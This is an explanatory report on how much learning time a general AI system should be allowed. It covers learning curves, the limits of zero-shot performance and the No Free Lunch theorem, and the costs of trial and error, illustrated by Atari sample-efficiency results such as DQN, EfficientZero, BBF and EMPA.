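# How much learning time a general AI system should need

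## What does it mean for an AI system to need time to learn?

Learning time is the time a system takes to get from first meeting a task to doing it to a stated standard. The idea applies to people, animals and computer programs, and psychologists have measured it since the nineteenth century. In artificial intelligence, it bears on the definition of a general system, which researchers usually call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Such a system can handle a wide range of tasks, including tasks its builders did not foresee. Even capable people are expected to need time to learn a new job, but there is much less agreement about how much learning a machine may need and still count as general.

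### Tasks, standards and curves

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines a task as having four parts: a state, a rule that generates situations from that state, a scoring function that grades each response and returns some feedback, and a rule that then updates the state. In chess, the situation is the position on the board and the response is a move. The feedback need not match the score and can be late or incomplete, as when a player learns at the end of a game that some move was bad but not which one.

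Whether a system can do the task then depends on where someone sets the passing score. Chollet gives each task a "sufficient skill threshold", above which a program counts as solving it, and he calls the threshold subjective. That seems right, since 90% accuracy would be enough for sorting junk mail but not for filling prescriptions. He also separates the learner from what it has learnt so far. At any moment the learner can produce a fixed snapshot of its ability on the task, and skill is that snapshot's average score over new situations.

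A learning curve plots skill, or error, against the amount of learning. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, give a formal definition for machine learning. Draw *n* examples at random, train the learner on them, and measure the expected error of the result on new cases. Then average over many such draws. In symbols,

R̄(n) = E[R(pₙ)],

where pₙ is the predictor that the learner produces from *n* random examples, R is its expected error on new cases, and E is the average over draws. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, whose work of 1885 usually counts as the origin of the idea, measured something slightly different: how many repetitions a person needs to memorise ever longer strings of meaningless syllables. His curves concern the recall of old material, whereas a machine-learning curve concerns cases the learner has not seen.

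Learning time is the point at which the curve reaches the standard. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, call this "time to threshold". They concede that the threshold may be arbitrary and that changing it can change how two methods compare.

### Two learners and a pile of letters

In an invented example, a town office wants a program that sends incoming letters to one of five departments and gets at least 90% of them right. Learner A has worked on another town's letters, so it starts at 60% correct, but its simple design gives it a ceiling of 92%. Learner B starts by guessing, which gets 20% correct, but its ceiling is 100%. A halves the gap between its accuracy and its ceiling with every 100 letters, and B does so with every 50.

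| Letters seen | A, % correct | B, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20 |
| 50 | 69 | 60 |
| 100 | 76 | 80 |
| 150 | 81 | 90 |
| 200 | 84 | 95 |
| 400 | 90 | over 99 |

The curves cross after about 80 letters, when both learners are near 74%. Although A started far ahead, B reaches the standard after 150 letters and A after 400. If the office had asked for only 70%, A would have reached it first, after 54 letters to B's 71. At 95%, B would have needed 200 letters and A would never have reached the standard, so A's learning time would be infinite.

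Both curves are exponential, a shape that Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, describes as the most common one for learning by repetition, though not the only one. For this shape the learning time has a formula. Let *s* be the starting error, *f* the lowest error the learner can reach, *c* the error that the standard permits, and *k* the number of examples that halve the remaining distance. Then

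learning time = k · log₂[(s − f) / (c − f)].

The formula gives 100 · log₂(32/2) = 400 for A and 50 · log₂(80/10) = 150 for B. A learner that already meets the standard needs no time, and the formula does not apply to it. Because of the logarithm, a head start that halved A's initial distance to its ceiling would save only 100 of its 400 letters.

Such crossings happen with real learners too. Viering and Loog cite a comparison of logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with decision trees, which are more flexible. The curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, with the simple model ahead on few examples and the flexible one ahead on many. Early performance can therefore be a poor guide to learning time. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, includes a test of successive halving, a procedure that gives every candidate a little data, drops the weakest and repeats with more data.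 The procedure almost always picked the best or second-best candidate among learners whose curves rarely cross, but did so less often among those whose curves cross frequently.

The number of letters measures experience, meaning the observations, actions and feedback a learner has had on the task. One can also measure learning time by the clock or by computation, the amount of calculation a machine performs. If A needs 400 letters and handles each in three seconds on a hundred processors, while B needs 150 letters and takes a minute for each on a single processor, A reaches the standard in 20 minutes and B in two and a half hours. But A uses 2,000 processor-minutes and B only 150.

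A learning time means little without a unit, and Novikov similarly criticizes claims about a curve's shape that don't name the quantity on the horizontal axis. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of systems that solve abstract visual puzzles, reports that even systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. Which unit suits a comparison with people is a separate and harder question.

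### What a learner brings and how it improves

Prior knowledge is everything a learner brings to a task, whether innate, taught or trained. Someone learning to drive a delivery van can usually already drive a car and read road signs, and has expected since infancy that solid objects will not pass through one another. Drawing on developmental psychology, Chollet lists four kinds of knowledge that people probably have from birth: knowledge of objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and elementary geometry. Learner A's 60% on its first letters also came from prior knowledge. Taylor and Stone call this kind of better start a jumpstart.

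In present-day AI, most prior knowledge comes from pretraining, the long training on general data that precedes any particular task. Pretraining sets the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine how it responds to an input. It can use enormous amounts of data, and researchers disagree about whether to count it as learning time. Taylor and Stone describe two options, which are to count a learner's earlier training along with its time on the new task, or to count only the time on the new task. In this report, learning time starts at first contact with the task, so pretraining counts as prior knowledge. This favors heavily pretrained systems, much as ignoring past experience favors an adult over a toddler.

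Zero-shot performance is how well a person or system does a task from its description alone, with no examples, practice or feedback on that task. A traveller who correctly fills in an unfamiliar customs form just by reading the questions has done it zero-shot. On a learning curve, zero-shot performance is the height at the left edge, where *n* is zero. It can be high only because of earlier learning or design.

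During in-context learning, a model improves at a task by using material in its current input, while its stored parameters stay the same. Similarly, if the same traveller gets the form wrong, they could follow the pattern of three completed forms that a clerk lays beside it. Once those forms are taken away, the traveller may be no better by next year than before. The model also loses what it picked up once the material leaves its input, unless something outside the model saves the material and supplies it again.

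Fine-tuning is further training on a task, and it changes the model's parameters. Similarly, a nurse who takes a six-week course in dialysis returns to the ward able to use the skill without the course notes.

Trial and error means acting, seeing the result and changing what one does next, as most people do with an unfamiliar shower. The term describes where the information comes from, whereas "in-context learning" and "fine-tuning" describe where the improvement is stored, so the labels can overlap. A model that plays an unfamiliar game with its past moves and their results in its input is learning both by trial and error and in context. If engineers later train its parameters on the record of those games, the trial and error provides data for fine-tuning.

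### Three demands on a general system

One could ask a general system to do every task without learning, to learn every task eventually, or to learn each task about as fast as a capable person. The letter-sorting learners show how much these demands differ in the learning time they allow. Suppose a capable new clerk needs 200 letters to reach 90%.

| Demand | Condition on each task | A (400 letters) | B (150 letters) |
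|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | Learning time is zero | fails | fails |
| Unlimited learning | Learning time is finite | passes | passes |
| Human learning time | Learning time is no longer than a capable person's | fails | passes |

A general system would have to meet the condition on its whole range of tasks, not just sorting letters. Requiring no learning means requiring zero-shot performance above the standard on every task. The purest example of unlimited learning is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a universal learner. Requiring a system to learn at a human pace needs a separate justification, since nothing in the mathematics of learning singles out that pace. This requirement also sets no limit for tasks that no person can master. Chollet would probably not mind, because he ties generality to tasks within human experience and rejects the aim of handling every possible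 task.

The familiar definitions of intelligence do not specify which of these demands a system must meet. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered about seventy definitions and condensed them into one, on which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition sets no deadline, so a machine that achieved each goal after ten thousand years of practice would satisfy its wording. Some entries in the collection do mention speed. The inventor Ray Kurzweil counts time among the limited resources that intelligence must use well, and a statement signed by 52 experts includes the ability to learn quickly.

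Informal debate is also divided. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a forum post, describes some people who doubt that neural networks can lead to AGI because the networks need so much more data than humans do, and others who imagine a superintelligence drawing impossible inferences from almost no data. The post argues that learning speed probably has mathematical limits, which would count against the demand for no learning but not against the other two.

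*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, contrasts definitions based on performance with definitions based on how efficiently a system acquires skills. The choice determines which systems count as AGI. A system that exceeds an educated adult on tasks that depend on knowledge can still do badly at unfamiliar puzzles, so it may meet a performance definition but not a skill-acquisition one. According to the paper, performance definitions can be so loose that existing systems pass trivially, and skill-acquisition definitions can focus so narrowly on one kind of abstract puzzle that they measure a talent for that kind of puzzle.

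The right test depends on whether the system is allowed time to learn. If it isn't, the examiner allows one attempt at each task and gives no feedback. The tasks must also be new to the system's developers, since success on tasks they have prepared for is weak evidence that the system can do others. Chollet warns that developers can "buy" skill at a known task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years' worth of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. It could play only a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players below champion level had found reliable ways to beat it.

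No test can refute the claim that a system will eventually learn everything. A system that fails after a million attempts might succeed after two million, and a flat learning curve does not prove that progress has ended. Novikov describes an 1899 study in which trainee telegraph operators temporarily stopped improving as they moved from hearing single letters to hearing words, and from words to phrases. While such a plateau lasts, it looks the same as a permanent limit. Support for the claim therefore has to come from a proof about how the system works.

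To compare a system's pace of learning with a human's, an examiner needs to measure how long people and machines take to learn the same unfamiliar tasks, in the same unit. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) attempts this with a benchmark of interactive environments. It counts the actions a system takes to solve an environment at first contact, and a system beats the benchmark if it matches or exceeds human efficiency on average across the private environments. The paper names data, time, computation and risk as resources and uses the number of actions to represent them all, a choice it calls opinionated. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), an earlier report on the same series of benchmarks, equates efficiency in actions with efficiency in learning. That goes too far, because a system can also save actions by computing for longer before each one, or because its pretraining happened to include similar games.

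## Why can no system do every task without learning?

No system can do every task from its description alone, however intelligent the system is, because some tasks depend on facts that it has had no chance to find out. The argument takes four steps:

1. Before its first attempt, a system has only its prior knowledge and the task's description to go on.
2. Some tasks come in several versions that share a description but need different responses, because success depends on a fact that the description leaves out.
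3. If the system's prior knowledge does not contain this fact either, the system has the same information in every version, so it chooses its response in the same way in every version.
4. A response that is right in one version is wrong in another, so the system cannot succeed reliably in all of them.

Choosing at random doesn't help. Suppose that version *i* is the real one with probability pᵢ, given everything that follows from the description and the prior knowledge. Suppose also that the system picks the response for version *i* with probability qᵢ. Its chance of success at the first attempt is then

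p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ ≤ the largest of the pᵢ,

because the qᵢ add up to at most 1. It may take a lot of reasoning to work out the probabilities and find the best bet, but further reasoning cannot raise the chance of success above that limit.

### A lock with 10,000 codes

Suppose a lock has four dials, and someone drew its code at random from the 10,000 possibilities. A wrong try gives no sign of how close it was. A child and a superintelligence would each have a 1/10,000 chance of opening the lock on the first try.

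A sensible searcher never repeats a code. Whatever order the searcher uses, the right code is equally likely to come first, last or anywhere between, so the average number of tries is (1 + 10,000)/2, or 5,000.5. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the general formula. If *n* of the |X| possibilities work, the average search takes

(|X| + 1)/(n + 1)

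tries. A lock with four working codes would therefore take about 2,000. At five seconds a try, the original lock takes about seven hours on average. Thinking a million times faster would save almost none of that time, since the searcher spends it turning dials.

Intelligence can still help if the codes are not equally likely. A searcher who knows that the owner used a day and month as the code has only 366 possibilities to try, and needs 183.5 tries on average. But that saving comes from prior knowledge about the owner. The searcher could also phone the owner and ask, which would be much quicker than trying codes, but then the information arrives after first contact with the task. (A lock that opens in several steps, with a sign of progress at each, is a different and much easier problem.)

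### Facts that ordinary tasks leave out

Few jobs involve guessing random codes, but many depend on facts that a newcomer can't know. The examples below are invented.

| Hidden fact | Example | How a newcomer finds out |
|---|---|---|
| A workplace's unwritten habits | The manager wants a phone call before any large order | A colleague's warning, or a first mistake |
| A particular machine's quirks | The left side of an oven runs hot | A test batch |
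| Other people's preferences | A client hates early flights | Asking, or looking at past bookings |
| Events after training | A supplier closed last week | Reading the news |
| Physical calibration | A van's brakes bite late | A few gentle stops |

Someone could have written most of these facts into the description, but calibration is harder to include. An experienced driver may not be able to describe how a brake pedal feels, and a robot with exact measurements of one van would still have to allow for wear, load and a wet road.

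Preferences are the easiest of these to study on a computer. *iPrefBench* (2026) consists of 130 phone tasks with missing details. The agent can infer some of these details from the user's history, such as which restaurant the user usually books. Only the simulated user knows the others, such as the time and the size of the party, so even a very capable agent would have to ask for them. One question may be enough, so the learning time can be a few seconds, but it isn't zero.

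Current models also miss much of what they could infer. *CUPID* (2025) tested whether models could work out a user's preference from earlier sessions. No model scored above 60% on F1, which rewards finding true details and penalizes adding false ones. In *Beyond expert users* (2026), all five models recommended items well when they were given a shopper's full preferences at the start, but none did as well when they had to learn those preferences through conversation. Part of the difficulty is that shoppers may not know what they want until they see the options, in which case nobody has the missing information when the task begins.

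### The No Free Lunch theorem

People often support the claim that no system can do everything with a theorem from Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. Let X be a finite set of candidate solutions and Y a finite set of possible scores. A problem is a function *f* that gives every candidate a score. An algorithm picks candidates one at a time, using only the candidates and scores it has seen so far, and never picks the same one twice. Then for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, any number of tries *m* and any sequence of scores *d*,

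Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where each sum runs over all possible functions *f*, and P is the probability that the algorithm sees exactly the scores *d* in its first *m* tries. Any measure of performance that depends only on the scores therefore has the same average for both algorithms.

Among all the functions that agree with the scores an algorithm has seen so far, an untried candidate has each possible score equally often. The past scores therefore carry no information about that candidate, and no choice of next candidate is better than another. As Wolpert later pointed out, this means that an algorithm that climbs is as good on average at finding low values as one that descends.

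The same result can hold for a smaller set of problems. In a sharper version described by Igel and Toussaint, all algorithms have equal averages over a set of equally likely problems exactly when the set is "closed under permutation". This means that shuffling which candidates get which scores in any problem in the set always gives a problem that is also in the set. The 10,000 possible locks form such a set, since shuffling the codes of one lock produces another, so no order of trying the codes beats any other on average.

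Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) draw a much larger conclusion in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that the theorem makes truly general AI infeasible, because no single algorithm works best for every problem, and that a system with finite energy would have to spread it too thinly over infinitely many tasks. The second argument may have some merit, but the theorem doesn't support the first, because a system can do a task to a stated standard without being the best at it. The theorem's algorithms also receive only scores, whereas real tasks usually come with a description.

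The largest gap is between all possible problems and the problems people actually have. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a piece of data. Almost all possible data are noise by this measure, since fewer than one string in 500,000 can be shortened by even 20 bits. Real data have much more structure. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets far below the length that random labels would need. Networks designed for images also found usable patterns in tables of data on subjects such as airline delays.

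Igel and Toussaint reach a similar conclusion for search problems. In most practical problems, similar solutions have somewhat similar scores, and limiting how sharply scores can change between neighboring solutions is enough to break closure under permutation. Closed sets are also rare. With four candidate solutions and two possible scores, Igel and Toussaint's formula gives 31 closed sets of problems out of 65,535.

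Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that the uniform average is a tool for proofs and not a description of the world. But he points out that knowing the world has structure is not enough to choose an algorithm, because the algorithm has to match that structure. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proposes a general way to match them. If simpler problems are more likely, some learners do better than others on average. Wolpert objects that arguments of this kind assume a particular distribution of problems. They do, but the assumption seems good, given how well a preference for simple patterns has worked in practice. Zero-shot success on unseen cases therefore depends on what the learner already knows or assumes, and the theorem does not set a low limit on how much that can be.

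Goldblum and colleagues also describe a worst-case theorem, which doesn't average over anything. For every learner, there is a task on which it probably does badly after seeing its training examples, even though another learner does the task perfectly. This theorem is closer to the information argument, because both are about whether one learner can handle every task.

### How far zero-shot performance reaches

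The best reply to the information argument is that tasks like opening the lock do require learning but don't matter much. Pretrained models were trained on descriptions of a vast number of workplaces, machines and people, and most hidden facts are far easier to guess than a random code. If 95% of offices file their invoices by date, a system that assumes this will be right in 95% of them. With broad enough training, very few tasks might be new in any important way.

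*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence for this view. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on real work that takes an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other experts compared the models' work with a professional's without being told which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time. That model is now more than a year old, so the figure probably understates what current models can do. Some failures were also easy to fix. Prompting GPT-5 to check its files carefully raised its win rate by five percentage points.

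However, each task came with its full context, including up to 17 reference files in the 220-task set. Patwardhan and colleagues left out physical work, tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, and communication between people. They also found that models did worse when given less context. So models can do a good deal of expert work at first sight if someone else has already gathered the facts, but gathering them takes much of a new employee's effort.

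Models can also do badly zero-shot even when the prompt contains every fact they need. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models 80 short programming problems. The top models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. The models then had to write the same programs in five deliberately strange languages, such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, and Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. The prompt included the language's documentation, but the best zero-shot score in any of the five languages was 6.2%. Adding three worked examples raised scores by only 0.8 points on average.

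This failure differs in kind from the one with the lock. The documentation specifies what every program does, so a good enough reasoner could write correct programs without ever running one. The models failed because they lacked a skill that a later model might have.

Practice made an enormous difference to some of these models. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, let agents run as many test programs as they liked in four of the languages and submit up to three answers per problem. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems, compared with about 2% zero-shot in the same languages. Its results in Brainfuck show where the improvement came from:

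| What GPT-5.4 had in Brainfuck | Problems solved, of 80 |
|---|---|
| Documentation only | 2 |
| Documentation and three worked examples | 2 |
| Up to five rounds of feedback per problem | 5 |
| Unlimited test runs, writing Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| Unlimited test runs, free to write Python that generates Brainfuck | 79 |

The comparison is rough because the first three rows come from Sharma and Chopra and the last two from the later paper, which used different software around the model. Still, trial and error seems to explain only part of the improvement. The rest came from the model's existing ability to use Python to avoid writing Brainfuck by hand. Feedback also helps little if a model can't use it. Kimi K2.5, a weaker model, had the same unlimited test runs and averaged 11.3% across the four languages.

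### Whether pretraining only moves the learning

A defender of the information argument can answer that pretrained models did learn these tasks, only earlier. The programming results support this. Sharma and Chopra counted 684,596 public code repositories tagged as Python on GitHub, 2,028 tagged as Brainfuck, and 11 tagged as Shakespeare, a language whose programs look like plays. The strange languages are also hard by design, so scarce data may not explain the whole gap, but the models would very likely be worse at Python if they had seen much less of it.

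This answer correctly explains where zero-shot ability comes from, but it doesn't show that a system must learn after first contact with a task. If we count learning time only from first contact, whether or not that is fair, a system whose pretraining covered every task would need no learning time.

No pretraining can cover every task, because some tasks depend on facts that don't exist yet when it ends. Someone may choose a lock's code at random this morning, or a shopper may form a preference halfway through a conversation. Retraining the system every night would shrink the gap, but the system would still lack a code chosen after the latest update. A search engine can help with last week's news, but using one is a very quick way of learning, because the system finds the fact after it has met the task. For many purposes, that may be as good as knowing the fact already.

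One could instead require a system to do only tasks whose descriptions contain all the necessary information. The information argument does not apply to this narrower requirement, and the remaining obstacles are skill and computation. But the requirement excludes much ordinary work, including most of the work in the table of hidden facts. Someone else would also have to discover the facts and write them down.

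For any system, however much it knows and however well it reasons, there are tasks it cannot reliably do at the first attempt, because success depends on a fact that neither its prior knowledge nor the task description settles. One example is opening a combination lock without being given the code. Such tasks might be rare, and a single question might be enough to learn some of them. A system could still do the great majority of human work zero-shot. People cannot reliably open the lock at the first try either, so a definition of general intelligence that required every task at first sight would exclude them along with every possible machine.

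## What decides how long trial and error takes?

A learner has to find out any fact it can't get from prior knowledge or the task's description, often by trying something and seeing what happens. How long this takes depends on the task as well as the learner. It takes longer when the options differ only slightly, feedback comes only after many steps, each result is slow to arrive, or mistakes have serious consequences.

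### Trying, observing and updating

After each try, a learner can update its estimate of how good the action was. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies trial and error, and researchers in it call the feedback a reward. One standard method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, it changes the estimate by the rule

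Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and max picks the best of the actions a′ available there. The number γ, just below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and α sets how far a single observation can move the estimate.

Suppose the estimate for jumping over a gap in a video game is 5 points. The player jumps, earns 1 point, and lands in a spot where the best action has an estimate of 8. With γ = 0.9, the value based on this jump is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2 points. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way toward 8.2, from 5 to 5.32.

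A learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate may miss a better one. In an invented example, a courier can take either of two routes to a depot. One gets her there on time on 60% of days and the other on 50%, but she doesn't know which is which. If she tries each route once and sticks with the one that got her there on time, tossing a coin if both or neither did, she has a 45% chance of settling on the worse route.

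Exploitation means using the best option found so far, and exploration means trying another to learn more about it. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, point out that exploration often lowers performance in the short term but is the only way to find something better. They also describe how a fairly good habit can reinforce itself, because a learner that trains on its own experience mostly sees the results of what it already does. A simple compromise is to exploit most of the time and otherwise take a random action. How much exploration is worthwhile depends on how long the learner can use what it finds, so a courier who leaves the job on Friday has little reason to explore on Thursday.

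### Small differences need many trials

Let *d* be the true gap between the two routes' success rates. After *n* days on each route, the observed rates differ by *d* on average, but luck typically shifts that difference by about √(1/(2n)) when both rates are near 50%. For the better route to be ahead with 95% probability, *d* has to be 1.645 times as large as this typical error, which gives

n ≈ 1.35 / d².

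| Gap between the routes | Days on each route | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 34 | 68 days |
| 10 points | 135 | 270 days |
| 5 points | 541 | 3 years |
| 1 point | about 13,500 | 74 years |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of trials. A more intelligent courier could not avoid this by thinking harder about her results, because the traffic varies by chance. She could save some days by stopping early if one route did much better at first, but the number of trials would still grow as 1/d². Tasks that involve less luck are faster to learn. If she knew that one route was never late and the other was late one day in ten, but not which was which, a single late arrival would identify the worse route. This would take an average of ten days on that route. If 50% punctuality is good enough, both routes meet the standard and she has nothing to learn.

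### Feedback after many steps

Most tasks involve several choices in a row. Suppose a machine needs a start-up procedure of ten steps, with four possible settings at each step, and only one sequence works. If the operator finds out only at the end whether the machine has started, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, and finding the right one takes about 524,000 tries on average. At a minute each, that is a year of continuous work. If a light shows after each step whether the setting was right, the operator makes at most three wrong tries per step, which is at most 30 in all and 15 on average.

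In general, with feedback after every *k* steps, the largest possible number of wrong tries is (10/k) · (4ᵏ − 1).

| Feedback comes after every | Most wrong tries |
|---|---|
| step | 30 |
| 2 steps | 75 |
| 5 steps | 2,046 |
| 10 steps | 1,048,575 |

Prior knowledge can save as many trials as feedback does. An operator who already knows five of the ten settings has only 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences left to try, even with no feedback until the end. An operator who can instead rule out two of the four settings at every step is also left with 1,024 sequences (2¹⁰).

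The Atari game Freeway shows the same problem in practice, because the player scores only by getting all the way across a busy road. According to *DyMoDreamer (2025)*, which describes a game-playing system of that name, random moves will almost certainly never score within the amount of play a common test allows. The system's designers therefore made its choices in Freeway almost free of randomness, so that it would not wander back and forth. This saved a great deal of exploration, but it relied on knowledge that the designers supplied.

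After reaching the goal for the first time, the learner still has to work out which of its actions helped. In the simplest form of Q-learning, the first success changes only the estimated value of the last action before the reward. The next success can change the estimate for the action before that, and so on, one step further back each time.

### Slow results and expensive mistakes

A count of tries leaves out how long each one lasts. A farmer who adjusts the sowing date after each harvest gets one result a year, so ten rounds of adjustment take ten years, and no computer can make the crop ripen sooner. As a rule,

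learning time ≥ number of rounds that must follow one another × time until each result.

The farmer can reduce the number of rounds by running trials side by side. With 135 plots of each of two varieties, one season might be enough to choose between them. But all the plots would share that season's weather, and different weather might favor the other variety. Side-by-side trials also help less when each choice depends on the previous result.

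Trial and error takes very little time in a simulator. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) note in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that the board-game program AlphaZero played 21 million games during training. A professional who plays five games a day would need 11,500 years to play that many. AlphaZero learned very little from each game, but this hardly mattered because computers can play games quickly and many at a time.

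Mistakes can also limit how much experience a learner can get. Jiang and colleagues say the usual reason reinforcement learning takes place mostly in simulation is that real-world experience is costly and dangerous. If the courier had a 1% risk each day of a career-ending accident, she would have only a 7% chance (0.99²⁷⁰) of completing the 270 days needed to detect a ten-point gap. In such a job, it is better to learn in other ways, such as watching someone experienced, practicing on a simulator, or predicting the result of an action before taking it.

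### DQN and the Frostbite challenge

Video games give quick feedback and restart after every mistake, so they are convenient for studying how a learner can manage with less experience. Modern research on them starts with DQN (deep Q-network), which Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2015. DQN combines Q-learning with a neural network that estimates the value of each possible action from the pixels on the screen. Its developers trained a new copy for each of 49 Atari games, and it reached human level or better on 29.

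Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, compared how much practice was behind those results. The human, a professional games tester, practiced each game for about two hours. DQN played each game for 200 million frames, which is about 924 hours, or almost 500 times as long. It also stored its experience and replayed each frame about eight more times.

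Lake and colleagues looked most closely at Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and must get inside before time runs out. After its 924 hours, DQN scored less than 10% of the tester's score. A later version that chose more carefully which memories to replay eventually reached 83%, but it learned slowly. It scored below 3.5% after two hours, 19% after 116 hours and 46% after 231. Random play scores about 1.5%.

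Ullman and Tenenbaum, two of the paper's authors, then tried the game themselves after each watching about two minutes of expert play on video. Ullman scored 7,810 points after about 15 minutes of practice and Tenenbaum 6,710 after at most 20, while the professional had averaged 4,335. This was an informal test with two players, and it compares single sessions with an average over 30. Ullman had scored only 3,510 five minutes earlier. Still, these flaws can't explain a difference between minutes and hundreds of hours.

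Feedback can come even later than it does in Frostbite, where the player earns points for each new ice floe. Without those points, DQN would have had to complete an igloo by accident before learning that igloos were worth building. A person can guess their value from the picture of a half-built igloo.

A reviewer of the paper objected that the comparison was unfair. People come to Frostbite after years of dealing with objects, animals and other games, whereas DQN starts from nothing, so the two are solving different problems. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that their point was that people learn new tasks quickly because they never start from scratch. This is a good reply, but it means the Frostbite result combines the effects of prior knowledge and learning method, and can't show how much of the gap comes from each. Other researchers have therefore run experiments that remove familiar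 cues from games.

### Getting more from two hours of play

The Atari 100k benchmark, which Kaiser and colleagues introduced in 2020, limits a system to roughly the tester's amount of practice. It covers 26 games and allows 100,000 actions in each. Since each action lasts four frames and the games run at 60 frames a second, this comes to 111 minutes. Researchers report the result as a human-normalized score,

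(system's score − random score) / (human score − random score),

so 0 means no better than random play and 1 means as good as the human.

Ye and colleagues' EfficientZero was the first system to exceed 1 on both the mean and the median across the games. It learns a model of the game that predicts what an action will lead to and how much reward it will bring. Before each move, it uses this model to search through possible futures and picks the move that leads to the best ones. Planning this way lets the system make some of its mistakes in the model instead of in the game, but it takes more computation.

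Ye and colleagues made three changes so that the model would be good after very little play. First, because reward is a single number and often zero, they also trained the model to match its prediction of the next situation to the next frame, which gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step. Second, they had it predict the total reward over the next several steps instead of the exact moment of each reward. In Pong, for instance, it is easy to predict that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but hard to predict on which frame. Third, they used the current model to correct lessons from old games, which the system had played when it was worse.

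BBF, introduced in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023), reached a similar level without any planning. It uses a much larger network than DQN's and makes eight updates for every action. DQN makes one update every four actions, so BBF makes 32 times as many. This much updating usually makes a network fit its earliest experience too closely. BBF therefore resets its final layers every 40,000 updates, moves its earlier layers halfway towards random values, and relearns from its stored play. It also spreads rewards backward faster by looking ten steps ahead in each update at first, and three later. *Reinforcement Learning (2024)*, an overview of the field, ranks the larger network as the most important of BBF's changes and the extra updates as the second.

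| System | Play per game | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 924 hours | 2.20 | 0.96 |
| EfficientZero | 111 minutes | 1.94 | 1.09 |
| BBF | 111 minutes | 2.25 | 0.92 |

The first two rows come from Ye and colleagues, and the third from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics (2026)*. The experience a program needs to reach roughly this level fell by a factor of 500 in six years, and the programs used no knowledge from outside the game. BBF also uses fairly little compute, about five GPU-hours per game compared with 34 for EfficientZero.

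Calling these results "human-level" is generous, however. A few easy games with enormous scores pull up the means. EfficientZero beat the human on 14 of the 26 games and BBF on 12, and Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge that no system had reached human level on all 26 without far more play. BBF also did worse on the 29 Atari games outside the benchmark. The human baseline is a person with two hours of practice, not an expert. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence (2025)* notes that even systems with average scores above 100 on this scale, which used much more play, remain far below human world records.

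### Learning the rules of a game

EfficientZero's model predicts what will happen, but it doesn't start with the idea that the screen contains objects. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built a system called EMPA that does. It assumes that a game consists of kinds of objects, rules for what happens when two kinds touch, and conditions for winning and losing. Its task is to find out which rules apply. After each observation, it updates the probability of each possible set of rules θ by Bayes' rule,

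p(θ | observations, actions) ∝ p(observations | θ, actions) · p(θ).

EMPA explores by arranging contacts between kinds of objects that it hasn't yet seen touch, even when this takes a long plan. With ten kinds of objects, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games, but about 125 observations would be enough to identify the right one if each could rule out half of the remaining games. The machine operator's million sequences would need only 20 such observations, but the operator's search is slow because a failed sequence rules out only itself.

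Tsividis and colleagues tested EMPA on 90 simple games with 300 people, 20 to a game. They displayed every object as a plain colored block, so that players couldn't guess its purpose from its appearance. They measured learning efficiency as

(levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / actions taken).

EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games. DDQN, an improved version of DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one version of Zelda, in which the player must fetch a key and avoid monsters, people and EMPA could finish all the levels within 500 actions. DDQN took 100,000 actions to finish four levels and never finished the fifth.

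People and EMPA also made fewer serious mistakes than DDQN. They typically touched deadly objects only a handful of times, while DDQN did so hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them. Such mistakes only waste time in a game, but they would rule out DDQN's way of learning for most physical work.

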